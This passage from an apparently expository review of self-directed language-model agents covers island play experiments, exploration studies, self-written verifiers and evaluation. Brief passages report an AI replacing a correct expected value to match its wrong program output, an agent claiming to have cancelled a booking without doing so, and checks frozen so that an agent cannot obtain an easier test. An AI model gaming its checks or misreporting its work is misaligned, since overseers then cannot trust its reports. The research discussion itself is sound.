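*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) applied a similar approach to commercial 3D games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent is a version of Gemini further trained on gameplay. It takes the screen image as input and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. A second Gemini model sets the tasks, and a third scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, so its parameters change, unlike those of the model behind Voyager.

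The SIMA Team reported three experiments with this kind of self-training. Two took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The third used Genie 3, a model that generates worlds for an agent to move around in.

| Experiment | Source of the practice tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills in ASKA | A fixed list | At first SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks, but eventually on all of them |
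| Progress through ASKA | Gemini | SIMA 2 got much further through the game's technology tree and built a shelter within an hour |
| Finding places and objects in Genie 3 | A fixed set in city scenes | Scores often rose by 25 points or more, and also rose on most tasks in natural scenes |

Only the second experiment tested Gemini as a task setter. The SIMA Team told Gemini to concentrate on skills that help a player progress, including gathering resources, crafting and building. Gemini also received the agent's scores, so it could assign more practice on weak skills. For example, SIMA 2 had trouble with the crafting menu and learned to use it after focused practice.

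In the final test, people gave the agent its instructions. The SIMA Team compared it with SIMA 2 before the extra practice, so the result doesn't separate the value of Gemini's choice of tasks from the value of any practice in ASKA. A comparison with random or hand-picked tasks, like the ones for Voyager, would have helped.

Google DeepMind (2025) says the improvement happens "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". That fairly describes the practice itself, but human gameplay made up most of SIMA 2's earlier training data. The SIMA Team also wrote the task setter's instructions and adjusted the scoring to match people's preferences.

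Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a successor to SIMA 2 as of early December 2026, but it has replaced the world generator. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a version with sound and more advanced physics, which could give agents like SIMA 2 more varied places to practise.

### Calculators, password generators and prime checkers

Nachkov and colleagues tried a much simpler agent. It runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It works in the folder that contains its own source code and can list, read and write files. Its instructions encourage it to be curious, explore the folder, and write down its tasks and progress.

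The agent did well when a person gave it clear instructions. In one test, it had to find the program that modelled an agent and predict the user's next question. It opened the main file, found a list of questions and correctly gave the one after the question it had just been asked. It did worse with vague requests, sometimes because it gave up too early or didn't explore enough.

Without a task from a user, the agent wrote the following programs over several runs:

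- a calculator
- a password generator
- a leap-year checker
- a prime-number checker
- a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit
- a palindrome checker
- several checkers for perfect numbers and square numbers

The agent solved its own tasks very well, but most of them were standard exercises for beginners. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to how common such tasks are in the model's training data. That is plausible, but the setting may also have contributed, since a folder of code suggests programming tasks, just as LMA3's kitchen suggested recipes.

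The agent also repeated tasks, depending on what it had written in its memory file:

| What the agent recorded | What happened in later runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the finished task | It proposed the same task again |
| The result, but not the task | It proposed the same task again |
| The task, the action and the outcome together | It proposed the most varied tasks |

The same weakness affected advice from users. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent changed its next task accordingly. But it didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

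Nachkov and colleagues present these as qualitative observations. They tried only one model and do not report how often the agent repeated a task or how much the three-part records helped. Their study can show that these failures occur, but not how common they are or whether a larger model would share them.

The finding about memory is the most likely to apply elsewhere. A stronger model may keep better records, but it still needs them if its parameters don't change between runs. A larger model also won't necessarily produce varied ideas, as Yu and colleagues found when they tested GPT-5.5 without example tasks.

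### Exploring before the task arrives

Nachkov and colleagues' agent didn't look through its folder unless the instructions encouraged it to, and then it often kept rereading the same files. An agent that hasn't learned much about its surroundings has little information for choosing a task.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well Qwen3-4B and other models explore. They placed each model in three kinds of text world, which involved housework, science experiments and crafting. The models had no task and could take up to 100 steps to find out as much as possible. For each world there was a list of $M$ checkpoints, such as places, important objects and things that the agent could use. The score was

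$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{checkpoints found}}{M}.$$

To test whether the exploration was useful, Ye and colleagues gave each model's findings to an ordinary copy of Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same worlds. The last column compares its success rate with and without the findings:

| Model that explored | Average coverage | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
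| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The smaller models often stopped early or got stuck in loops, like the agent that reread its files. Claude Opus 4.5 found most of the checkpoints without special training in exploration. So the aimless exploring that Nachkov and colleagues saw is probably more a weakness of their small model than of language models in general.

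Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks taught it to go straight for a goal and explore less. Poor exploration can be worse than none because it fills the prompt with incomplete or irrelevant information. In the household world, findings from only 10 steps of exploration lowered the success rate, even when they came from a model trained to explore.

Ye and colleagues' remedy was to train on both activities with GRPO. In five out of six attempts, the agent had a task and earned a reward for completing it. In the sixth, it had no task, and its reward was its coverage. They then compared agents that started on a task immediately with agents that explored first and wrote a summary for themselves. The figures are average success rates for Qwen3-4B:

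| Training | Starts the task immediately | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the agents that had trained for it. The combined training also helped when the agent went straight to the task, which suggests that it taught more than how to use the extra steps. The agent's failed attempts support this, since 63.4% of its actions in them were repeats after training on tasks alone, compared with 24.9% after the combined training.

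Designers still decide what counts as good exploration, because the reward depends on their checkpoints. Once trained, an agent can explore a new world without a list of checkpoints. The experiments always gave the agent a task after it explored, so they don't show whether better exploration would lead an agent to propose better tasks of its own.

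## What agents do when given no task

Voyager, LMA3 and Nachkov and colleagues' agent were all either told to come up with a task or had a program step that prompted them for one, but the island agents had neither. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) quotes Nathan Cloos as saying that his team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see what such agents do when nobody directs them.

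### Thirty hours on the island

Cloos and colleagues put an agent they called Eko on a simulated 110-metre island. Eko was the coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, and twelve cubes, a rock and a ring that Eko could carry, stack and throw. Eko read a list of every object's position, size and colour, with no pictures, and typed commands such as `Jump` and `Throw`.

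Thirteen copies of the agent started from the same state. Every hour, a program cleared each agent's conversation and reset the island, keeping only the agent's own files. One was a log of events, and another held what the agent had learned, such as routes and techniques. The model's parameters never changed, so after thirty hours an agent differed from a new one only in what it had written down.

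Cloos and colleagues describe agent 9's run in the most detail:

| Hour | What agent 9 did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Decided to climb the Spire and fell short |
| 2 | Reached the top by jumping from cubes stacked on the rock |
| 3 | Found that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes |
| 4 | Spelled "EKO" with 31 cubes |
| 5 | Lost the ring in the sea and laid out a heart in its memory |
| 10–11 | Used the ring as a basketball hoop, then rolled the rock at ten cubes set up as bowling pins |
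| 13 | Found that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher |
| 15–30 | Laid a different pattern on the ground every hour, including several constellations |

The other agents developed differently. Eight of the thirteen climbed the Spire, one of them only in the last hour, and four built a column of at least ten cubes. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, and each time it checked a list of its earlier figures and chose a new one. Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube in the sea. According to Wright, it then built a memorial from four blocks, walked around it and stood in the middle for the rest of the session.

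All thirteen runs used the same model and starting point, so the differences between them must have begun with randomness in the model's output. The memory files probably widened these differences, because each agent began every session by reading about what it had done before.

### Goals that the agents changed or dropped

Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with four features that scholars associate with play: inventing unnecessary rules, returning to an activity in altered form, treating objects as something they are not, and pursuing goals for their own sake. Agent 1, for example, put eight cubes around a monument and hopped from one to the next without touching the ground. Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in it as the hour hand.

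The agents also revised their goals. Agent 1 decided to put the ring on top of the Spire, but the ring was too wide. It tried the next platform, failed again and left the ring on a lower one. ARTUE could not have made a change like this without a rule for it. Weakening the goal does no harm here because nobody needed the ring to be on the Spire. Agent 10, by contrast, cancelled its own juggling record when it noticed that the timing was impossible, and tried again under a stricter rule.

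A language model read the records of 23 runs and listed every episode with at least one of the four features:

| Agent | Runs | Episodes | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

The Kimi and Codex agents took up a much narrower range of activities. Only one Codex agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground. The Codex agents spent more of their time resting or working on their own files. However, each model used its own coding assistant, which may explain part of the difference. In a separate ten-hour comparison of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each feature of play, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

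These numbers depend on models' judgements. Claude Opus 4.7 used a fixed list to label the activities of agents that ran on the same model, and Claude Opus 5 scored the three Claude models for play. The simulator recorded where each agent went, which gives some of the labels independent support. For example, its records confirm that the eight agents that wrote about climbing the Spire had climbed it. The simulator has no similar record of whether an arrangement of blocks was make-believe.

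### How much the instructions did

Cloos and colleagues ran five Claude agents without the file that described Eko as curious, and with a much shorter system prompt in place of the one that began by calling Eko "a being living in your world". They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.7 doesn't need to be described as curious to act this way, though a moderate effect might not show up in five runs.

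Those five agents were still encouraged in other ways. Whenever an agent stopped, a program sent it the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The blank file for knowledge also came with advice to mark entries as verified or as hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that reads this every hour has a reason to run experiments, so some of the scientific behaviour may come from the advice.

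In earlier trials without the hourly restarts, the agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck doing nothing, so the experiment can't show how long the activity would last by itself. Even with restarts and reminders, some agents rested. After finishing a spiral galaxy, agent 9 answered several reminders in a row with only a full stop.

### Four goals the agents had not practised for

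To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them four *held-out goals*, which evaluators choose and withhold from an agent until the test. Each of the thirteen experienced agents had one hour per goal on a fresh island. Thirteen new agents, running the same model but with blank memory files, attempted the same goals.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Without experience |
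|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every tower had more than 4 blocks |

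The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so anyone who builds a third must have discovered that throwing the rock makes more cubes. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would still occur about 4% of the time.

During the test, one of the new agents built two towers, declared that this was the maximum possible and went exploring. Near the rock it noticed a cube that had not been there before. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and eventually had five towers. The researchers had given this agent a goal, but it found out how to exceed its first result only after it had stopped working on that goal.

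In the experiment, thirty hours on the island helped with three of the four goals. Testing whether play was a better use of that time than practice would require a third group that spent thirty hours on assigned exercises, and perhaps a fourth that followed a fixed programme of exploration.

### Erasing a technique and erasing a mistake

Because everything an agent had learned was in its files, Cloos and colleagues could delete a single piece of knowledge and test the agent again. They did this with three agents, running the original and edited versions five times on each goal.

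| Agent | What they erased | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | That throwing the rock hard makes new cubes | It built two towers on average instead of six |
| 7 | The false belief that blocks must be thrown, not placed, to stack them reliably | It built taller towers |
| 1 | The technique of throwing in mid-jump | It needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but got more objects up there in total |

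Agent 2's scores on the other three goals stayed the same, so the editing probably didn't simply damage its memory. Agent 1 probably got its second result because it fell back on carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable than throwing.

This is strong evidence that a written note can convey a skill and that a wrong note can block one, but weak evidence of how often either happens. Cloos and colleagues selected the three agents, and the five repetitions all test the same notes, so they are not independent cases of learning.

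Agent 12's files contain a clear example of a harmful note, although nobody tested the agent without it. The agent recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts the body about two centimetres, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. The template included an instruction to trust verified entries, so the agent had reason never to try jumping onto platforms again, though other agents did this successfully throughout their runs. A classical planner with a wrong action schema has the same problem, except that a person wrote the schema and can correct it.

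### The throw that the designers didn't know about

Cloos and colleagues had put the cube-making rock on the island for the agents to discover, but they did not expect the mid-jump throw. A block thrown straight up from the ground at full speed reaches 19.55 units, just below the top of the Spire at 20. Agent 1 tried throwing a block while jumping and expected it to reach about 26 units, but it reached 32.24.

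The agent suspected that the block had gained some of the body's upward speed. But a jumping body also releases the block from higher up, which could have explained the result instead. To tell the two explanations apart, the agent planned a throw on the way down, when the extra height should still help a little but the body's fall should hold the block back.

| Throw | Highest point |
|---|---|
| Standing on the ground | 19.55 |
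| Rising, 0.20 seconds after the jump command | 32.24 |
| Falling, 0.35 seconds after the jump command | 16.27 |

The falling throw came out lower than the standing one, as the agent had predicted. The simulator's code confirms the explanation. It calculates the block's starting velocity as

$$\vec v_{\text{block}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the chosen speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ the direction of the throw and $\hat y$ a unit step upwards. The last term is the one that the agent had inferred. The designers had not asked for it. Codex, the AI assistant that wrote this code for them, had added it unprompted.

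Agent 1 understood the effect only roughly. It never measured the 0.35, and when it later threw from a raised platform, it predicted a height of 54 and got 62. Five other agents also discovered the effect and tested it properly, but their explanations were not always as good. One concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the island's physics does not include air.

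### Agents with nothing but a notebook

A year earlier, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task and no world to act in. They could write to a memory and send messages to a person, who answered but never started a conversation. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and free to do what it wanted. Each time the agent finished, the program restarted it with its last answer as a note to itself. Szeider ran each of six models three times, with ten of these cycles per run.

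Szeider sorted the runs into three groups. Some agents started projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and the rest wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent recalled what it knew about how ants find paths, invented a search method with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code step by step and found four bugs. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle.

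With three runs per model, the pattern for any one model is uncertain, but GPT-5 and o3 are unlikely to have produced projects in all six of their runs by luck. The person's messages also influenced the choice of activity. The Gemini agent chose to study itself after the person told it that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. An Opus agent moved on to scientific theories of consciousness after the person questioned a comparison it had drawn with Gödel's theorems.

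No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is somewhat reassuring, but the runs were short and the agents had few means of doing anything else.

### Agents that read and then did nothing

These agents are less active in some settings. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of invented public-service records, such as city budget proposals or hospital staffing tables. Each folder contained things that needed attention, including pending reviews and gaps in the data. Three prompts let the agent choose what to do, for example "Do what you want." A fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Runs lasted up to 50 turns.

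| | Free to choose | Asked for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Produced a file or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In 80.3% of the free runs, the agent wrote no file and was still running when it reached the limit. Most of these agents kept reading, and agents spent more than a quarter of all turns in the study rereading files. In about a third of the free runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some agents that seemed idle may have been waiting.

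In an almost empty folder, the same models produced something in 16.0% of runs, which is not clearly different from 18.7%. The choice of model mattered much more than the folder's contents. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, although about half of its runs yielded only boilerplate.

Most of the ten models were small or more than a year old, and a later test suggests that stronger models would do more. When Kozachek and Srivastava told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the open problems in 87% of its runs, while nine other models did so in 3.1% of theirs. But in 35% of its runs, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a file that contradicted the records. The university where the study took place later chose Mistral-Small-2603 for advising applicants. It was one of the least productive models, but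 none of the files it wrote in the tests contradicted the records.

Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4. In the folders, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. In Szeider's program, which restarted it after every answer, it spent ten cycles on experiments and philosophy. Part of this difference comes from how the studies measured activity, since Szeider counted any text and Kozachek and Srivastava looked for files or tasks. Still, the difference suggests that what an agent does without a task depends a good deal on whether something keeps restarting it.

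The island differed from the folders in almost every respect. The agent on the island ran on a newer model and had far more time, a memory, reminders to continue, and objects that moved when it threw them. No study has varied these factors one at a time. Ye and colleagues also found that open-source models explored little when they had no task, so the choice of model probably explains part of the difference in behavior.

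### Where the goals come from, and whether anyone enjoys them

Together, these experiments show that some language-model agents set their own goals without being asked, keep them for hours, and change or drop them. The kind of goal depends on the model, and many models set hardly any.

The agents' goals, which included bowling, constellations, hearts for lost things and essays on identity, are all common subjects in the text that the models learned from. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain Eko, because the agents learned facts about an island that did not exist when the model was trained. Both can be right, since a model may take the idea of basketball from its training and still have to find out how far a cube flies.

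The model may also have been continuing a story about a curious castaway. The five runs without the description of Eko make this less likely, but an island, a body and a diary may be enough to suggest the story. Neither study looked inside the models, so neither shows what process leads a model to one goal rather than another.

The paper's criteria for play concern only behaviour, so they don't show whether Eko enjoyed any of it, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether it experiences anything. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, told Wright that he thinks of Eko as akin to "an alien animal". Asking the models doesn't help much. Szeider gave each of his six models the full history of each of the eighteen runs and asked it to rate itself from 1, for no experience at all, to 10, for experience as rich as a human's. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9, and the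 same history could receive a 1 or a 9 depending on which model rated it.

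## Checking success on a task the agent invented

Agent 10 on the island saved a false juggling record to its memory file and corrected the file only after rechecking the timing. Any system that invents its own tasks can make this kind of mistake. Unlike a benchmark task, an invented task has no answer key or test, so the system also has to produce the verifier.

A verifier can pass an attempt that failed (a *false positive*) or fail an attempt that succeeded (a *false negative*). False positives usually do more lasting damage, because most of these systems store or train on whatever passes. For example, a false success would replace a longer real one in LMA3's store of action sequences.

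### Four kinds of check

Suppose a block-moving agent has given itself the task "lay the blocks in a straight line". It could check the result in several ways:

| Kind of check | What goes in | What comes out | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical goal test | The final state as a list of facts, and the goal as a condition | True or false | The facts can't express the goal |
| Distance to a target state | The final state and one target state, both as numbers | A distance, which counts as success below some limit | It rejects other states that also meet the goal |
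| Model as judge | The goal in words, with a record of the attempt or the state after it | A verdict, sometimes with advice | The model misreads the evidence |
| Generated code | The final state, and any answer the agent gave | Pass or fail | The code has a bug, or tests for the wrong thing |

The blocks-world facts `on`, `ontable` and `clear` don't record where on the table a block stands, so a logical test for whether three blocks are in a line would need a new fact, such as `inline(a,b,c)`, and a program to determine whether it holds.

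A distance needs a target position $t_i$ for each block. If $p_i$ is the block's actual position, the total distance is

$$d = \sum_i \lVert p_i - t_i \rVert.$$

If the target is a row along the edge of the table, a row there with one block 2 cm out of place has a distance of 2. A straight row 10 cm further in has a distance of 30, so the bent row scores better on this check.

Colas and colleagues describe an agent called ELLM that makes a similar comparison in words. A captioning program describes the agent's current state, and the reward depends on how similar the description is to the goal. The agent can therefore pursue only goals that the captioner can describe and that can be recognized from a single state, which excludes goals such as taking an onion to the counter *after* opening and closing the dishwasher.

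LMA3 can handle that goal because its language model processes the record of the whole attempt. The model also receives a list of goals and labels each one as achieved or not. When Colas and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 100 attempts, it had marked 9% of the 44 failures as successes and 9% of the 56 successes as failures.

Voyager's critic is a second copy of GPT-4 that receives the task and the agent's current state. It decides whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to do. Wang and colleagues found that the agent discovered 73% fewer items without the critic. The critic sometimes missed indirect evidence of success, such as spider string in the agent's inventory after it had beaten a spider.

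### A hundred failed attempts

How much harm a 10% false positive rate does depends on how often the agent really succeeds. Suppose that an agent fails 100 times, and that the verifier passes 10 of those failures as well as every real success. The table adds different numbers of real successes to the same 100 failures:

| Real successes | True success rate | Apparent success rate | Share of passes that are real |
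|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 100 | 50% | 55% | 91% |

An agent that keeps setting itself harder tasks will often be near the top of this table. It would then train on ten failures for every real success, and the false positive rate could rise because training reinforces whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

The same verifier would also mislead a proposer. Under Absolute Zero's reward, an impossible task should earn the proposer nothing, because every attempt at it fails. But if the verifier has a 10% chance of passing each failed attempt, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts will pass, making the task look hard but possible. The proposer would earn an average reward of 0.47 for the impossible task, compared with 0.65 for a task of ideal difficulty.

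Large projects need checks with much lower error rates. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write about 1.03 million command-line tasks, each with code to test the final state. They allowed four attempts per task and kept 50,733 attempts that passed. At that scale, tests that wrongly accepted just 1% of failed attempts would have let through about 41,000 false successes.

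### Tasks that come with their own tests

One way to catch bad verifiers is to try them on attempts with known results. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, built this into the format of a task. Their proposer first explores the available tools and data, then writes four things:

1. an instruction in English
2. a verification function, which is Python code that returns success or failure
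3. an example solution that should pass
4. three failure cases that should not pass

In the example given to the proposer, a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one and cancel another order. The verification function looks up both orders in the shop's database and checks the old item, the new item, the payment method and the cancellation. This is close to a classical goal test, since several facts about the final state must all be true. One failure case orders the wrong replacement, and another also charges the wrong card.

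A program resets the database and runs all the code. If $V$ is the verification function, $s^*$ the state after the example solution and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ the states after the failure cases, the task survives only if

$$V(s^*) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(s_1) = V(s_2) = V(s_3) = 0.$$

Otherwise the proposer receives the error message and can revise the task.

To see what each filter contributed, Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write retail tasks under three versions of the rules. One author then inspected 50 attempts for each version by hand. They counted a failure on an impossible or unclear task as a false negative, even if the code worked properly.

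| What a task had to pass | Share of tasks that passed | Errors in the inspected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The verification function runs | 47.7% | Many false negatives |
| The example solution also passes | 9.5% | Fewer false negatives, more false positives |
| The failure cases also fail | 5.2% | No false positives, still many false negatives |

Checking each function against its example solution made false positives more common among the functions that passed, because a function that accepts everything always accepts the example. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 functions accept everything, and that 8% of the other 980 accept their own example solution. About 98 functions pass, and the share that accept everything rises from 2% to 20%. Testing each function on a single failure case is enough to identify the ones that accept everything, because they accept that case too.

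Even with no false positives in 50 attempts, the true rate could be several percent. Most of the remaining false negatives came from instructions that left something out, such as "Help me return one of my latest orders", which doesn't specify the order. Running the code can't reveal this omission, because the proposer has already chosen an order.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 of its own tasks in each of four settings, using only the attempts that passed. They compared this with an earlier method called PAE, in which the model proposes tasks without exploring first and judges its own attempts. The figures are success rates on existing benchmark tasks:

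| Setting | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

Web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the average gain. The two methods differ in how they propose tasks and how they check them, but a second experiment helps separate these effects. In that experiment, a 70B model attempted the tasks and the 8B model learned from all its attempts, whatever the verdict. The average was 32.2% with Self-Challenging tasks and 30.1% with PAE's. Since the gap nearly closed when verdicts weren't used, much of PAE's weakness probably came from its verdicts, although the larger model may also have handled vague tasks better.

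### When the test repeats the mistake

If two verifiers each pass 10% of failures and their errors are independent, only 1% of failures will pass both. When one model writes both the solution and the test, the errors often aren't independent.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, showed this by training a small model to misread "at most" as "less than". The model then wrote tasks in English, along with programs to calculate the answers. Asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 5, 8 are at most 5, such a program returns 1 instead of 3. Python runs it correctly, but the answer key is wrong. In the first round of one run, the key contained the misreading in all 431 tasks that they could check. (Absolute Zero mostly avoids this problem because its questions are about what the code does.)

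After three rounds of training on these keys, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time when the misreading mattered. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs, the figure rose to between 23% and 58%. A real system might not have a copy known to be free of the error.

The correction also introduced a new error. When the limit wasn't in the list, the model more and more often counted the next number above it. For the list 3, 5, 8 and "at most 6", it might answer 3 instead of 2. Its count was too high in 18% to 38% of its answers to such questions. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks produced by the task-writing models were of this kind, so training almost never tested it.

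Models make similar mistakes without anyone planting them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed programs for engineering simulations and found that in 28.5% of the cases it analysed, the program and the model's own reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one case, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its program's wrong output.

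Current models more often write verifiers that are too strict than too lenient. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks and tested them on hidden solutions. The verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of the invalid ones.

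In the records that Yin and colleagues examined more closely, at least 88% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution. A single correct example would expose such a verifier, so the example solution in Self-Challenging is useful despite its side effect. However, an example solution can miss narrower errors. For a credit-card task, Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless look-up, and its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra's own trial solution didn't use the look-up, so it could not have revealed the omission.

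### Reward Engine

Office work often has no single correct final state. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that puts the completion rate at 92% when the source data give 78%. Checking that the file exists would not catch the error, and a model that only reads the report might not either.

Their system writes *testcases* for things that must be right, such as the percentage, and *rubrics* that grade quality as fail, partial or full. Each criterion has a check that can run again later, using either code or a model's judgement of specific evidence. The check returns a receipt with its verdict, for example "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". If the file won't open, the receipt records that the check didn't run, which is different from finding an error in the report. The system builds and uses the checks as follows:

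1. Three models draft requirements from the task alone, then revise them after seeing a few attempts.
2. A builder turns each requirement into a check.
3. The system tries the checks on examples that should pass, examples that should fail, and near misses. Other models label these examples without seeing the checks.
4. It repairs faulty checks, but accepts a repair only if it fixes a mistake and loses none of the verdicts that were already right.
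5. It freezes the checks while the agent uses them to revise its work. Any further changes wait until the next round.

Freezing the checks prevents the agent from improving its score by getting an easier test. A panel of models then chooses among an ordinary attempt, the revised version and a third attempt made with different advice.

Feng and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 50 office tasks and 104 tasks from a benchmark called Claw-Eval. The benchmarks' own graders provided the scores:

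| | Office tasks | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, ordinary attempts | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Average score, chosen version | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Passed in all three runs, ordinary attempts | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| Passed in all three runs, chosen version | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Passed in all three runs, always the revision | 56.0% | 87.5% |

When the graders ranked one version above another, the frozen checks did not reverse the order in 82.3% of pairs for the office tasks and 80.5% for Claw-Eval. The average score clearly improved only on Claw-Eval. For the office tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 4.0.

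Always submitting the revision gave the most consistent results, so the panel's choice may add little. The procedure also uses many more model calls than an ordinary attempt, and Feng and colleagues did not compare the two with equal compute. People had written all the tasks, so the experiment tests whether a system can invent the checks, but not whether it can also invent the tasks. If the models that label the examples share a misreading, the rule for accepting repairs will preserve it.

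### What makes a task checkable

A task is checkable only if success leaves evidence that the verifier will see. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system for writing verifiers, therefore starts by listing that evidence. It instructs the model to declare a requirement unchecked if nothing on the list can show whether the agent met it. When the agent's messages and the final state disagree, the verifier relies on the state, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

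The instruction must also contain everything that the test requires, unlike the request to return "one of my latest orders". The test must fail on the starting state. Zhou and colleagues removed 40% of the airline tasks from their benchmark because an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

Finally, the test has to accept different valid solutions and reject near misses. "Lay the blocks in a straight line" could become "with all three blocks on the table, put their centres within 5 mm of one straight line". Suppose that the agent's code checks only the centres:

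| Arrangement | Correct verdict | Verdict of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered blocks, as at the start | Fail | Fail |
| A row along the edge of the table | Pass | Pass |
| A diagonal row | Pass | Pass |
| A row with the middle block 2 cm out | Fail | Fail |
| A three-block tower | Fail | Pass |

The tower passes because its blocks' centres lie on a vertical line. Requiring `ontable` for all three blocks fixes this. But no example can show whether 5 mm is the right limit, because the original instruction didn't say how straight the line had to be.

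## Judging an agent that sets its own tasks

An agent that picks its own tasks can have almost any success rate, depending on how hard those tasks are, even if there is a flawless test for each one. Suppose one agent sets itself 100 trivial tasks, such as picking up a block, and completes 95 of them (95%). Another sets itself 20 hard tasks, such as building a bridge that can carry a ball, and completes 8 (40%).

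Those figures could come from two copies of the same program. Let $m(d)$ be the share of an agent's tasks that have difficulty $d$, and $p(d)$ its success rate on them. Its overall success rate is

$$R = \sum_d m(d)\,p(d).$$

On a benchmark, the evaluators fix $m$, so an agent can raise $R$ only by getting better at some of the tasks. An agent that sets its own tasks also controls $m$. If both copies can do 95% of trivial tasks and 40% of hard ones, the whole difference in $R$ comes from which tasks they chose to attempt.

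Changes in success rate over time are just as hard to interpret. A system that keeps its goals at medium difficulty, as Goal GAN does, will have a middling success rate throughout training, however much it learns. Counting successes doesn't help either, since the first agent would have 95 and the other 8.

### Tasks with a known human time

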